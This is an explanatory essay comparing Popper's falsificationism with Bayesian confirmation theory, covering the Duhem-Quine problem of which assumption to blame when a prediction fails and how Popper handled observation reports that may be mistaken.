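# Popper's falsificationism and Bayesian confirmation when observations can be mistaken

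## What is in dispute between Popper and the Bayesians?

Falsificationism and Bayesian confirmation theory are two accounts of how observations bear on scientific theories. The Viennese philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) set out falsificationism in a German book of the mid-1930s, which he translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He held that scientists propose bold theories and try to refute them. A theory that survives stays in use until it fails a test or a better theory replaces it. Bayesian confirmation theory is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the calculation of chances appeared in 1764, after his death. Bayesians hold that evidence supports a theory by raising its probability and counts against it by lowering that probability.

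Popper and the Bayesians agree that a genuine exception refutes a general theory. They disagree about whether favourable evidence makes the theory more probable, and they have different ways of handling a reported exception that may be mistaken.

### What one swan can do

The stock example is "all swans are white". This is a universal theory, a statement about every case of a kind, so it covers even swans that nobody will ever see. Popper uses it in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book, to show that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. The next one may be black. Percival (2015) recounts in *Confirmation versus Falsificationism* Bertrand Russell's point that even someone who had looked at every swan in a finite universe would still have to add that there were no more, which is itself a universal statement.

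One black swan is another matter. The argument from it has a form that logicians call modus tollens:

If T, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not T.

Let T be the theory that all swans are white and O the prediction that the swan on this lake is white. (Deriving O from T also requires the fact that the bird on the lake is a swan.) If the swan is not white, T is false, and anybody who accepts the premises "if T, then O" and "not O" but rejects this conclusion contradicts himself. But the argument from "if T, then O" and "O" to "T" is invalid. Percival illustrates this by supposing that anyone with a cold sneezes. If John is not sneezing, he has no cold, but if he is sneezing, he may have a cold or there may be pepper in the air.

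Popper called this the asymmetry between verification and falsification. It comes from the logical form of universal statements, and it reverses for statements of existence. A single black swan verifies "there is a black swan somewhere", while no number of white ones refutes it. Refuting "all apples are green" also verifies "there is a non-green apple", so refutations and verifications always come in pairs, and some critics conclude that the asymmetry is an illusion. But the scientific laws Popper had in mind are the universal statements in these pairs, which can be refuted but not verified. Popper replied, in Percival's retelling, that the critics might as well call positive and negative numbers perfectly symmetrical because they share many symmetrical properties.

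Popper used this asymmetry to build a test for whether a theory belongs to empirical science. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines a theory as falsifiable if at least one possible statement of observable fact contradicts it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it. Falsifiability is thus a logical property that a theory has or lacks before anyone makes an observation. Falsification, by contrast, happens when people reject a theory because they have accepted a statement that contradicts it.

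### The bird, the sight of it and the entry in the notebook

"An observation of a black swan" can mean the event, a black swan being on the lake at seven in the morning. It can also mean the experience, a dark, long-necked shape in somebody's field of vision, or the report in the warden's notebook, "black swan, north shore, 7 a.m." Each can easily occur without the others. A black swan may cross the lake when nobody is watching. The warden may see a dark shape that is really a white swan covered in oil, or a goose in bad light. He may also see a white swan and write down the wrong word, or lie.

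Only a statement can serve as the premise "not O" in modus tollens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* sets out an argument for this by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Evidence rules out a hypothesis when the two are inconsistent, and only propositions, the things that can be true or false, can be inconsistent with each other, so a bird, for example, can't contradict a hypothesis. Williamson also argues that only propositions have probabilities, which is less secure because on some interpretations events have them too. Still, anyone who reasons from evidence needs it in a form they can grasp and state in an argument.

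Philosophers disagree more about how the experience bears on the statement. Donald Davidson held that an experience can cause a belief but cannot be a reason for it. John McDowell disagreed. He held that people see *that* the swan is black, so the experience already has a content that can support a belief. Popper's view was close to Davidson's. He held that experience can prompt people to accept a basic statement (his term for a singular statement of observable fact) but cannot justify it.

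Another problem, more important than the dispute about experience, is that a statement about the world is easily confused with a statement that someone reported it. "There was a black swan on the lake at seven" contradicts "all swans are white", but "the warden reported a black swan on the lake at seven" does not, because the warden could be mistaken. Philosophers often move from one kind of statement to the other without comment. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) presents the statement that a certain object is a non-white swan as the "observation report" of a non-white swan, which does no harm as long as every report is true.

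### Confirmation and Bayes' theorem

Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees and that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. They disagree about how much more rationality requires. Some accept any degrees of belief that obey the rules, while others think the evidence narrows the choice a great deal, perhaps to a single correct value.

In ordinary speech, to confirm something is to settle it. In most Bayesian writing it is to make it more probable, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* introduces the term. Evidence that lifts a theory from a probability of 1 per cent to 10 per cent confirms it in this sense, though the theory remains very probably false. (Some authors use "confirmed" for a theory whose probability is high, whatever it was before. Here it always means a rise.)

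To calculate the rise, write P(T) for the prior probability of the theory, before the evidence E comes in, and P(T | E) for its probability on the supposition that E is true. By definition

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E).

The same definition, with the letters exchanged, gives P(E | T) = P(T and E) / P(T), so P(T and E) equals P(E | T) × P(T). Put that into the first line and the result is Bayes' theorem:

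P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E).

An identical line holds for not-T, the hypothesis that the theory is false. Divide the one by the other and P(E) drops out:

P(T | E) / P(not-T | E) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)].

The odds of a theory are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. P(E | T) is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods, P(E | T) / P(E | not-T). This form of Bayes' theorem is convenient because it doesn't require P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard to assess. But it does require P(E | not-T), which can be just as hard to assess because not-T covers every rival to the theory, including those nobody has thought of.

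The theorem relates only probabilities that a person holds at one time. Calling the left-hand side the *new* odds requires a further rule, conditionalisation. Under this rule, someone who learns E and nothing more should replace P(T) with the old P(T | E), which becomes the posterior probability. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* explains the rule by the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions. Someone who would think a theory 70 per cent probable supposing that E happened should think it 70 per cent probable on learning that E did happen.

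Suppose an observer at the lake starts with even odds, or 1, that all swans are white, and the only alternative considered is that one swan in ten is black. Suppose also that the observer meets swans at random and identifies every one correctly. The likelihood of seeing a white swan is then 1 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false, so each white swan multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

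| Evidence | Odds of "all swans are white" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 white swan | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 10 white swans | 2.87 | 0.74 |
| 50 white swans | 194 | 0.995 |
| 50 white swans, then 1 black | 0 | 0 |

The probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, which is the Bayesian counterpart of Popper's point that favourable cases cannot verify a universal theory. The last row is the counterpart of modus tollens. If all swans are white, the probability of meeting a black one is 0, so the ratio of likelihoods is 0/0.1, and multiplying 194 by this ratio gives 0. The result would be the same even after a million white swans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general result that if a theory, together with the background assumptions, logically excludes an outcome, observing that outcome reduces the theory's probability to zero, given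 those assumptions.

When the evidence is free of error, Popper and the Bayesians agree about refutation. If an observation contradicts a theory, Popper deduces that the theory is false, and the Bayesian assigns it probability zero.

### Where they part

The same entry also describes a kind of refutation that has no equivalent in modus tollens. Suppose a scientist thinks theory A is up to 1,000 times as plausible as theory B. If the evidence is then less than 1/100,000 as probable on A as on B, the posterior probability of A must fall below 1 per cent. The evidence is consistent with A, so nobody can deduce from it that A is false, but few people would bet on A. For a Bayesian, outright falsification is one end of a scale, and most evidence falls somewhere between the two ends.

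Popper rejected the other half of that scale. He wrote that he never assumed that successful predictions could establish theories "as 'true', or even as merely 'probable'". He called a theory that has passed severe tests "corroborated", by which he meant an appraisal of how well it has stood up, not a probability. *Corroboration and Probability* (Vincent, 1963) reports that Popper claimed a "mathematical refutation" of every theory that equates corroboration with probability, including John Maynard Keynes's.

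One of Popper's reasons is an old worry about induction, the inference from observed cases to general laws. If observing white swans makes "all swans are white" probable, some principle must justify that inference. The principle needs its own justification, so either the justifications go on for ever or somebody accepts a principle about the world without evidence. Bayesians do not appeal to a separate principle of induction, but they do need a prior, and Popper could fairly ask where the even bet in the swan example came from.

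He also argued that in an infinite universe the prior probability of any universal law is zero. If so, no evidence could raise a law's probability, because zero odds stay at zero whatever multiplies them. One way to reach this result is to treat the law as an endless list of independent predictions, each with the same fixed probability below 1. If that probability is 0.99, a thousand predictions have a joint probability of about 0.00004, and the figure approaches zero as more are added. But independence assumes the very point in dispute, that even a thousand white swans have no bearing on the colour of the next. In the swan example the predictions are not independent. The probability that the next swan is white starts at 0.95 and reaches 0.9995 after fifty white ones, rising fast enough that the endless product converges to one half. A Bayesian therefore seems free to reject the zero prior.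 The essay *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* likewise disputes two of the three assumptions in what its author takes to be Popper's main argument.

Popper's remaining objection is to high probability as an aim. The statement "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has a probability of 1 and conveys nothing. He wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say", and a theory that prohibits a lot is more exposed to refutation. Bayesians can answer that they measure support by the rise in probability, and that the probability of a statement that starts at 1 cannot rise. Their arithmetic also favours risky predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that when a theory T logically implies evidence E, the probability of T given E is P(T)/P(E). A theory that starts at 0.05 rises to about 0.056 if it correctly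 predicts something that was 90 per cent probable anyway, and to 0.5 if it correctly predicts something that was only 10 per cent probable. This fits well with Popper's admiration for Einstein, whose theory of gravity made a prediction about the bending of starlight that contradicted the older physics. Arthur Eddington tested that prediction during the eclipse of 1919. Both sides value this sort of test, but they disagree about whether passing it is a reason to think the theory more likely to be true.

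So far we have assumed that there really was a black swan. Scientists usually have only a record, such as the warden's notebook, a photographic plate or a column of figures from an instrument, and the record can be wrong. Popper knew this, and wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because it is always possible to call the experimental results unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* remarks that the logic of falsification is simple but its application is not, since bias and errors of measurement can produce results that only seem to conflict with a theory.

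"All swans are white" does not imply that nobody will ever report a black one, so modus tollens cannot refute the theory from the existence of such a report alone. If the theory is true, the likelihood of such a report is small but not zero. A Bayesian who treats the report as certainly true and conditionalises on it reduces the theory's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it, even if the warden who reported the swan admits the next day that it was a goose. Popper has to explain what entitles scientists to use "not O" as a premise when their only source for it is somebody's word, and the Bayesian has to explain how far the theory's probability should fall when the report may be mistaken.

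## Why does a failed prediction not say which assumption is wrong?

The warden's entry, "black swan, north shore, 7 a.m.", counts against the theory that all swans are white only with the help of other assumptions. Write T for the theory and A for the auxiliary assumption that the bird on the north shore was a swan. (An auxiliary assumption is anything further that scientists must assume in order to derive a prediction from a theory or to trust the instrument that tests it.) T and A together entail the outcome O, that the bird was white. Write R for the report, here the entry in the notebook, and I for the assumption that the warden saw and recorded the bird's colour correctly. In a laboratory, I would cover the instrument and whoever reads it. R and I together entail that the bird was black, and so that O is false. The whole argument runs:

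If T and A, then O.
If R and I, then not O.
R.
Therefore, T, A and I are not all true.

The argument is valid. If T, A and I were all true, O would follow from the first premise and not-O from the other two, which is a contradiction. But the conclusion is a disjunction: T is false, or A is false, or I is false, and perhaps more than one of them is. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and the argument excludes only the one in which all three are true. T is true in three of the seven that remain. If T has nine assumptions for company instead of two, the argument excludes one combination out of 1,024, and T is true in 511 of the rest. (These are counts of possibilities, not probabilities.)

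Concluding that T is false requires adding A and I as premises. Modus tollens then works as before, but the refutation of T is only as secure as A and I are. The Duhem problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), is the problem of deciding which of the jointly refuted assumptions to give up.

### Duhem and the missing bands

Duhem claimed in 1894 that no experiment in physics can condemn a single hypothesis in isolation. According to Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, the claim was new at the time. Duhem (1954), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a posthumous English translation, illustrates it with Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light.

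In polarised light the vibrations are all in one direction. Franz Neumann had assumed that this direction is parallel to the plane of polarisation, but many of his colleagues doubted it. Wiener directed a polarised beam at 45 degrees onto a glass plate, so that the reflected light met the incoming light. If Neumann was right, the two beams should have produced alternate dark and light bands parallel to the glass. The bands did not appear, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

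Neumann's proposition is T here. Duhem then lists some of the assumptions Wiener used to derive the bands: light consists of simple periodic vibrations, these vibrations are at right angles to the ray, and their average kinetic energy measures the intensity of the light. These make up A. Wiener also assumed that the coating of his photographic plate reacted more or less strongly according to the intensity of the light, which belongs to I. Duhem says that the error may lie among the propositions used to establish whether the bands appeared, as well as among those used to predict them.

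The mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition is compatible with Wiener's result if the intensity of light depends on the average potential energy of the vibrating medium instead of its kinetic energy. A physicist could therefore keep T by changing one assumption in A.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess the cause of the illness from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and inspect the wheels one by one.

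Duhem did not think that every science had this problem. A physiologist can test whether the anterior roots of the spinal nerves carry movement and the posterior roots sensation by cutting an anterior root and checking whether the body part loses movement but keeps feeling. Duhem thought that careful common sense was enough for such an observation. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, agrees that some hypotheses escape the problem but finds examples in physics too, such as Kepler's first law, which says that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. If a planet's observed positions do not lie on such an ellipse, the law is false, and no other theory of motion is needed to show it.

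Gillies can say this because he starts from observation statements that everybody provisionally accepts. An astronomer who has only a column of recorded positions still needs I, since a badly mounted telescope would also put the points off the ellipse. Refuting a law from a report therefore requires I, even if the law is simple enough not to need A.

### Quine and the whole of science

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the argument much further in *Two Dogmas* (Quine, 1951). He proposed that statements about the external world face experience "only as a corporate body", and he included logic and mathematics in the system that has to fit experience. When an experience conflicts with the system, people can choose among many revisions. They can hold any statement true "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, but no statement is immune to revision. For example, Quine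 mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the logical law that either a statement or its negation is true.

Quine thought that this freedom extended even to statements very close to experience, such as that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Suppose a visitor walks the length of the street and sees only wooden houses. She can still maintain that there are brick houses there by "pleading hallucination", which in the notation above means rejecting I. Quine wrote that we would normally change our minds about Elm Street instead, because we tend to disturb the rest of our beliefs as little as possible.

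Gillies objects that the group of assumptions under test is much smaller than the whole of science. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus in the 1840s relied on many assumptions, but the claim that bees collect nectar to make honey was not one of them. Gillies seems right, because a contradiction between O and not-O gives no reason to doubt a statement that wasn't used to derive either. But the smaller group still contains more than one assumption, so the failed prediction still doesn't show which one is wrong.

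### Can a scientist always keep the theory?

The schema proves that logic does not show which assumption is wrong. This is easily confused with the much stronger claim that a scientist can reasonably keep any theory whatever happens. *Duhem's Thesis, Observationality, and Justification* (1975) addresses the stronger claim, asking whether a theory whose predictions fail can always be "reasonably defended" with alternative auxiliary hypotheses.

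Duhem thought it could be unreasonable to keep defending a theory even when logic allowed it. His example is Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of projectiles by adding one correction after another. According to that theory, light travels faster in water than in air. Biot gave up the theory after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem insists that logic did not compel Biot to do so, because Foucault had refuted only the whole system from which the prediction came, and physicists could have built another system on the idea of projectiles. But Duhem also says that Biot would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out much longer.

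Good sense is a weak method, though. Duhem admits that it is vague and that both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it. Duhem's own record also casts doubt on it. Gillies points out that he rejected atomism, James Clerk Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity, which he treated in a wartime booklet as an aberration of the German mind. Gillies accepts the idea of good sense but regards it as the start of an analysis, which still has to explain what good sense consists of.

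The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked the strong claim more directly in *The falsifiability of theories* (1962), which is directed at Quine as well as Duhem. Suppose T and A entail O, but the actual outcome is O′, which is incompatible with O. It is always consistent to say that A is false, but that does not explain O′. A proper rescue of T requires a new auxiliary, A′, that together with T entails O′. Grünbaum's main argument is that logic does not guarantee that such an A′ exists, at least if we exclude trivial candidates. The statement "if T, then O′" is always available, but it explains nothing. We have to find out case by case whether a serious A′ exists.

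The search for the wrong assumption ended differently for Uranus and Mercury. By the 1840s Uranus was departing from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory and their list of known planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and changed the list. They worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. Mercury also departed slightly from its calculated orbit. Its point of closest approach to the sun was advancing too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century in Simon Newcomb's figures of 1898, which is little more than a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity, which yields an extra advance of about 43 seconds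 per century, within Newcomb's margin of error.

Vulcan would have met Grünbaum's requirement for A′, since a planet of the right mass in the right orbit would account for Mercury's motion, but Vulcan did not exist. A reasonable defence of a theory therefore needs an auxiliary that yields the actual outcome and also survives tests of its own. The strong claim requires that somebody can always find such an auxiliary for any theory, and neither Duhem nor Quine gives an argument for that.

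Grünbaum's argument that a rescue is not guaranteed does not show that any particular theory is beyond rescue. He therefore also offered a counterexample to the modest claim, a case from geometry in which he thought one could refute a hypothesis separately. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, argues that the counterexample fails, but also considers the strong claim unreasonable and denies that Duhem ever made it. Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, likewise complains that critics have attributed to Duhem views that fit Quine better. On this reading, the modest claim stands and few people defend the strong one.

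### Is a mistaken observation just one more false auxiliary?

Assumption I looks like any other in the schema. If the warden mistook a white bird for a black one, R is still true, because the entry is in the notebook, but I is false. A philosopher who accepts Duhem's argument may think observational error needs no further discussion.

This works only if we take the report as given. Suppose a physicist tests a prediction about the voltage of a battery and reports, "the dial read 5.17". Inferring that the voltage was 5.17 volts requires assumptions about the meter, and Duhem stresses that a physicist cannot interpret a single reading without theory. If the meter was faulty, I is false. But perhaps the dial read 5.71 and the physicist transposed two digits. Then the error is in R rather than I, so the argument has a false premise.

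The physicist can instead use the report "the notebook says 5.17" and move the assumption that she copied the dial correctly into I. A copying error then means that an auxiliary assumption is false. But somebody could also get the new report wrong, for instance by misreading a badly written 1 as a 7. She can repeat this step, making the premise a little safer each time by adding another assumption, but the argument still needs some R that she takes as given. Without one there is no contradiction, and nothing in the schema counts against T, A or I.

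Blaming A also has different consequences from blaming I. If the meter was sound and A is false, the prediction failed, and we have to explain the actual voltage. If I is false, the prediction may have been correct, and we have to explain how the wrong number got into the notebook. That is often much easier, since people misread dials every day, so it is tempting to blame I. An excuse such as "she must have misread it" may also have no consequences that anyone can check later, whereas a new planet should be visible through a telescope.

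### Finding the faulty part

Some philosophers separate a logical from an epistemic form of the Duhem problem. The logical problem is that a failed prediction doesn't by itself show which assumption is false. The epistemic problem is deciding which assumption to blame, given everything else scientists know about the system they are testing. The epistemic problem can have a good solution, but only because scientists can use information beyond the failed prediction. Any proposed solution can then be judged by what information it adds and whether scientists are entitled to use it.

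Popper's reply to Duhem and Quine is best read as an answer to the epistemic question. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) concedes that scientists can sometimes test only a large part of a system, or all of it, and that deciding which part to hold responsible is then "sheer guesswork". This does not bother him much, because he thinks that all theories are guesses. Reynolds (2018) notes in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* that Popper also wrote elsewhere that the investigator often has to rely on "scientific instinct", which sounds a lot like Duhem's good sense.

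But he thought scientists can often do better than guess. They can compare two systems that share the same background knowledge and differ only in the theory being tested. Suppose T₁ with background B entails O, while T₂ with the same B entails not-O. If the outcome is not-O, the first system is false and the second has survived. Popper admits that the result refutes only T₁ and B together, and that a later experiment may show that part of B was responsible for the failed prediction. But for the time being, the scientist has a reason to prefer T₂.

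His second suggestion comes from logic. Mathematicians show that an axiom is independent of the others by finding a model in which it fails and the others hold. Similarly, a physical counterexample that satisfies every assumption of a theory except one might show that this assumption is independent of the rest. Popper's example is the law of parity, roughly the principle that nature does not distinguish between left and right, which physicists had recently given up.

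Both suggestions help, but each needs something the failed prediction does not supply. To know that a counterexample satisfies all the other assumptions, scientists must already have grounds for accepting those assumptions. And two real theories seldom differ in only one assumption. Duhem saw that the projectile theory in Foucault's case also included hypotheses about how water attracts particles of light.

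Popper's comparison has a further weakness when the report may be wrong. Both systems contain the assumption that the observer and the instrument are reliable (I), because it is part of B. If the instrument is faulty, the comparison favours the wrong theory without revealing the fault. To test I, scientists have to vary the instrument while holding the rest fixed, as Popper proposes doing with the theory.

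Astronomers were testing possible explanations separately even before they found Neptune. Reynolds recounts that in the 1820s Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel wondered whether Uranus was departing from its predicted orbit because gravity depends on what a body is made of. He swung pendulums of different materials, found no such effect and dropped the idea. The experiment did not involve Uranus, so it could remove one possible explanation without settling the others.

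The same approach works for reports. Suppose a second warden, who has not spoken to the first, also records a black bird on the north shore. Write I₁ and I₂ for the assumptions that each of them is reliable. The first report shows that T, A and I₁ are not all true, and the second shows the same of T, A and I₂. Anyone who keeps T and A must now reject both I₁ and I₂. This is still logically possible, and Bayesians try to calculate how improbable it is. The answer depends largely on whether the two wardens could have made the same mistake. If both might have seen a white swan covered in oil, the second report adds little evidence, and catching and washing the bird would be a better test.

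## How did Popper deal with observations that may be mistaken?

Popper thought that nobody could prove a statement such as "there is a black swan on the north shore" but that anybody could test it, for example by washing the bird. If the black comes off, the statement is false, and the theory that all swans are white is safe for now. Popper proposed rules for deciding when scientists should accept such a statement and reject the theory it contradicts.

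### Two meanings of "falsifiable"

Popper accepted that no falsification is certain, though critics often raise this as an objection to him. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) traces the objection to two meanings of "falsifiable". In the logical sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible basic statement contradicts it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable in this sense because it contradicts the statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Vienna Volksgarten between 10 and 11 on the morning of 16 May 1934. Popper remarks that this statement is false, but only the contradiction matters. In the practical sense, a theory is falsifiable if somebody can prove conclusively that it is false, and Popper held that no empirical theory meets this standard.

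Popper already wrote in a manuscript of 1930–33 that people can protect any theoretical system from empirical falsification, and in his German book of 1934 he denied that anyone can ever conclusively disprove a theory. Readers kept attributing to him the view that theories can be conclusively falsified, so for the English edition he added "or strict disproof" to a warning against insisting on strict proof.

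Popper argues that the asymmetry between refuting a universal theory and verifying it remains even if refutations are uncertain. He separates the question of whether the premises are true from the question of what follows from them. True basic statements may refute a universal theory, but they can't verify one.

The reply is correct, but it shows only that we have to give up the theory if we accept the statement that there is a black swan. Someone who prefers to keep the theory can reject the statement without making a logical error. Popper therefore also needed to explain when scientists should accept such a statement.

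But Popper warned against making too much of the uncertainty. Ernest Rutherford had accepted J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which the positive charge fills the whole atom. Then his students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, and about one in 20,000 bounced back. Rutherford compared this to a fifteen-inch shell rebounding from tissue paper. Such a rebound was logically possible on Thomson's model, so the experiment did not conclusively disprove the model, but Rutherford replaced it anyway.

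### What counts as a basic statement?

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) sets a formal and a material requirement for basic statements. The formal requirement is that they assert that something exists or happens at a particular place and time, as in "there is a black swan on the north shore at seven". "There is no black swan on the north shore at seven" is therefore not a basic statement.

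Popper's requirement prevents trivial verifications of universal theories. "All swans are white" implies, of any place, that if there is a swan there, there is a white swan there. That conditional is true of every place without a swan. If it counted as an observation, every such place would verify both "all swans are white" and "all swans are black". Under Popper's requirement, a universal theory can contradict a basic statement but cannot entail one without further premises.

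The formal requirement also affects Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame. Popper points out that a basic statement can combine the starting conditions of a test with the failure of the prediction. "There is a pointer here" and "no pointer here is moving" together amount to "there is a pointer at rest here". Similarly, "the bird on the shore is a swan" and "the bird on the shore is not white" amount to "there is a non-white swan on the shore". Anyone who accepts this statement has already accepted the auxiliary assumption that the bird is a swan, so modus tollens directly refutes the theory that all swans are white. Doubt about the auxiliary remains as part of the doubt about whether to accept the basic statement.

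The material requirement is that the event must be observable, so that other people in a suitable position can test the statement. Popper left "observable" undefined, but he said he could just as well have referred to the position and movement of large physical bodies. He wanted to keep private experience out of the premises. He thought that "I see that this table is white" had no advantage for testing over "this table is white", though it may look safer. It is a claim about the speaker's mind, so others find it harder to check than a claim about the table.

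We also cannot verify a basic statement by looking carefully. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone experiences at a given moment, because "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in regular ways. A glass of gin looks the same, but it won't freeze in a kitchen freezer. Similarly, calling something on the lake a swan implies that it would respond to thrown bread in ways that a painted decoy would not.

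The premise of a refutation has to be a statement about the lake, not about the entry in the warden's notebook. But Popper agrees that scientists use records, such as certificates from a testing laboratory, and says they can re-examine these if they need to, for example by measuring the reaction times of the experts who did the tests.

### Where does testing stop?

The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843) saw a difficulty in trying to justify every statement in science. If only statements can justify statements, each justification needs another, without end. The alternatives are to accept some statements as dogma or to hold that perceptual experience can justify statements, a view Popper calls psychologism. Popper calls the choice between dogma, infinite regress and psychologism Fries's trilemma. Fries chose psychologism, as most empiricists have.

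Some of Popper's contemporaries in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to make philosophy scientific, replaced experiences with "protocol sentences", which record them. In Otto Neurath's example, Otto records at 3.17 a thought he had at 3.16 about a table he had observed at 3.15. Neurath accepted that a protocol sentence can be wrong and that scientists may delete one that conflicts with their system. Popper considered this a notable advance, but he complained that Neurath gave no rules for deleting sentences, so anybody could defend any system by deleting whatever was inconvenient. It seems fair to judge Popper's own account by whether it gives rules that prevent this.

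Popper responds to the trilemma by accepting a mild form of all three options. Scientists test a basic statement by using some theory to deduce further basic statements from it. For example, "there is a black swan on the north shore", together with common knowledge about oil and detergent, implies that the bird will still be black after a wash. Scientists can test that statement in the same way, and so on without end. In practice, they stop at a statement that is easy to test and that they are likely to agree on.

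Stopping at an accepted basic statement is dogmatic, but Popper considers the dogma harmless because anybody can resume the tests. He considers the infinite chain of possible tests harmless too, because nobody is using it to prove anything. He requires only that scientists *can* test every statement, not that they have done so. Perceptions cause people to accept basic statements, but in his view they can no more justify one than "thumping the table" can. If the investigators disagree, they go on testing or start again.

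Popper compares the decision to a jury's verdict. The law determines which question of fact the court puts to the jury, just as a theory determines which observations matter. The jury answers the question, and the judge combines the answer with the law to derive a judgment. Jurors' convictions may lead them to vote one way or the other, but Popper denies that these convictions justify the verdict. He points out that one court may require a simple majority and another a larger one, so the same convictions can lead to different verdicts. A verdict may also be false, which is why courts can quash it.

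The comparison makes Popper's position look weaker than it is in one respect. He says that a jury's verdict can be challenged only on procedure, not on content. But a scientist who doubts that there was a black swan on the shore can question how the wardens reached their agreement and can also check their report by trying to catch the bird.

Popper also compares science to a building on piles above a swamp. The builders drive the piles down until they can bear the load "at least for the time being", without reaching firm ground. If the building later needs more support, the builders can drive the piles deeper.

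### When does a report refute a theory?

For Popper, scientists have falsified a theory only if they have accepted basic statements that contradict it. But he adds that "a few stray basic statements" are not enough, since they might be mistakes. The contradicting effect must be reproducible, meaning that anybody can obtain it again by following instructions. He says every experimental physicist has seen effects that appear in the laboratory for a while and then vanish for good. He calls these "occult effects" and thinks no serious physicist would publish one as a discovery.

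Popper's example is Dayton Miller, who had helped to reproduce Albert Michelson's failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In the 1920s Miller obtained a positive result at Mount Wilson in California. Later tests were negative, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error. Nobody can arrange a test of sea serpent reports, however, so Popper thinks scientists should suspend judgement on them instead of calling the witnesses liars.

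Popper also requires scientists to state the effect as a low-level hypothesis, which he calls a falsifying hypothesis, and to corroborate it with tests of its own. Corroborating the hypothesis that there is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would be enough to refute "all ravens are black". People can go and check this hypothesis, even though it is not a universal law. For the swans, the falsifying hypothesis might be that a pair of black swans is nesting on the north shore. The wardens could test it by looking for the nest, trapping the birds and washing them.

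The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how many times scientists must reproduce an effect. Popper answered that in some cases the number is "not even once". If a visitor to the zoo learns that the white ravens have died, he can still question witnesses and look at documents. One bird in a cage can be better evidence than a hundred sightings at dusk, because anyone who doubts the report can look at the bird again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes slightly too far when it says that for Popper a single counter-instance is never sufficient in practice.

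Popper noticed a possible regress in his own rule. Scientists need a corroborated falsifying hypothesis before they accept a basic statement that refutes a theory, and they need other accepted basic statements to corroborate that hypothesis. He replied that the strict rule covers only statements that would falsify a well-tested and so far successful theory. So the wardens can record a white swan with much less trouble than a black one. That seems sensible, because more depends on the black one. But it creates a bias towards established theories, and a true report of a very rare event may never count against them.

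Repetition is also a limited safeguard. If oil leaking from a boatyard blackens a lake's white swans every week, the wardens will keep seeing black swans, and the effect will be reproducible. Different tests of the falsifying hypothesis, such as washing the birds or comparing their calls, may expose the mistake when more sightings would not.

### Which excuses does Popper allow?

A scientist can also protect a theory by changing something else, such as a definition. Popper associates this with conventionalism, the view that laws of nature are conventions that scientists choose for their simplicity. One conventionalist held, for instance, that lead's melting point is part of its definition, so a similar substance with a different melting point wouldn't be lead. A birdwatcher could likewise define swans as white and deny that a black bird is a swan. As other ways to protect a theory, Popper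 lists using ad hoc hypotheses, which people invent only to remove a conflict, and doubting the experimenter's competence or honesty or the theorist's skill.

Popper concedes that conventionalism is consistent and that logical argument cannot defeat it, so he asks scientists to decide not to use its methods. He allows them to add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable. The planet that Adams and Le Verrier added to save Newton's theory qualifies, since astronomers could work out from it where to point their telescopes.

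The rule can be hard to apply. Popper's example of an acceptable auxiliary hypothesis was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. His example of an unacceptable one was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's contraction hypothesis, which says that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect that Michelson was looking for. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did, and Popper admitted the mistake, adding that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity. If Popper could misjudge his own example, scientists will sometimes reject an auxiliary as empty because nobody has yet worked out how to test it.

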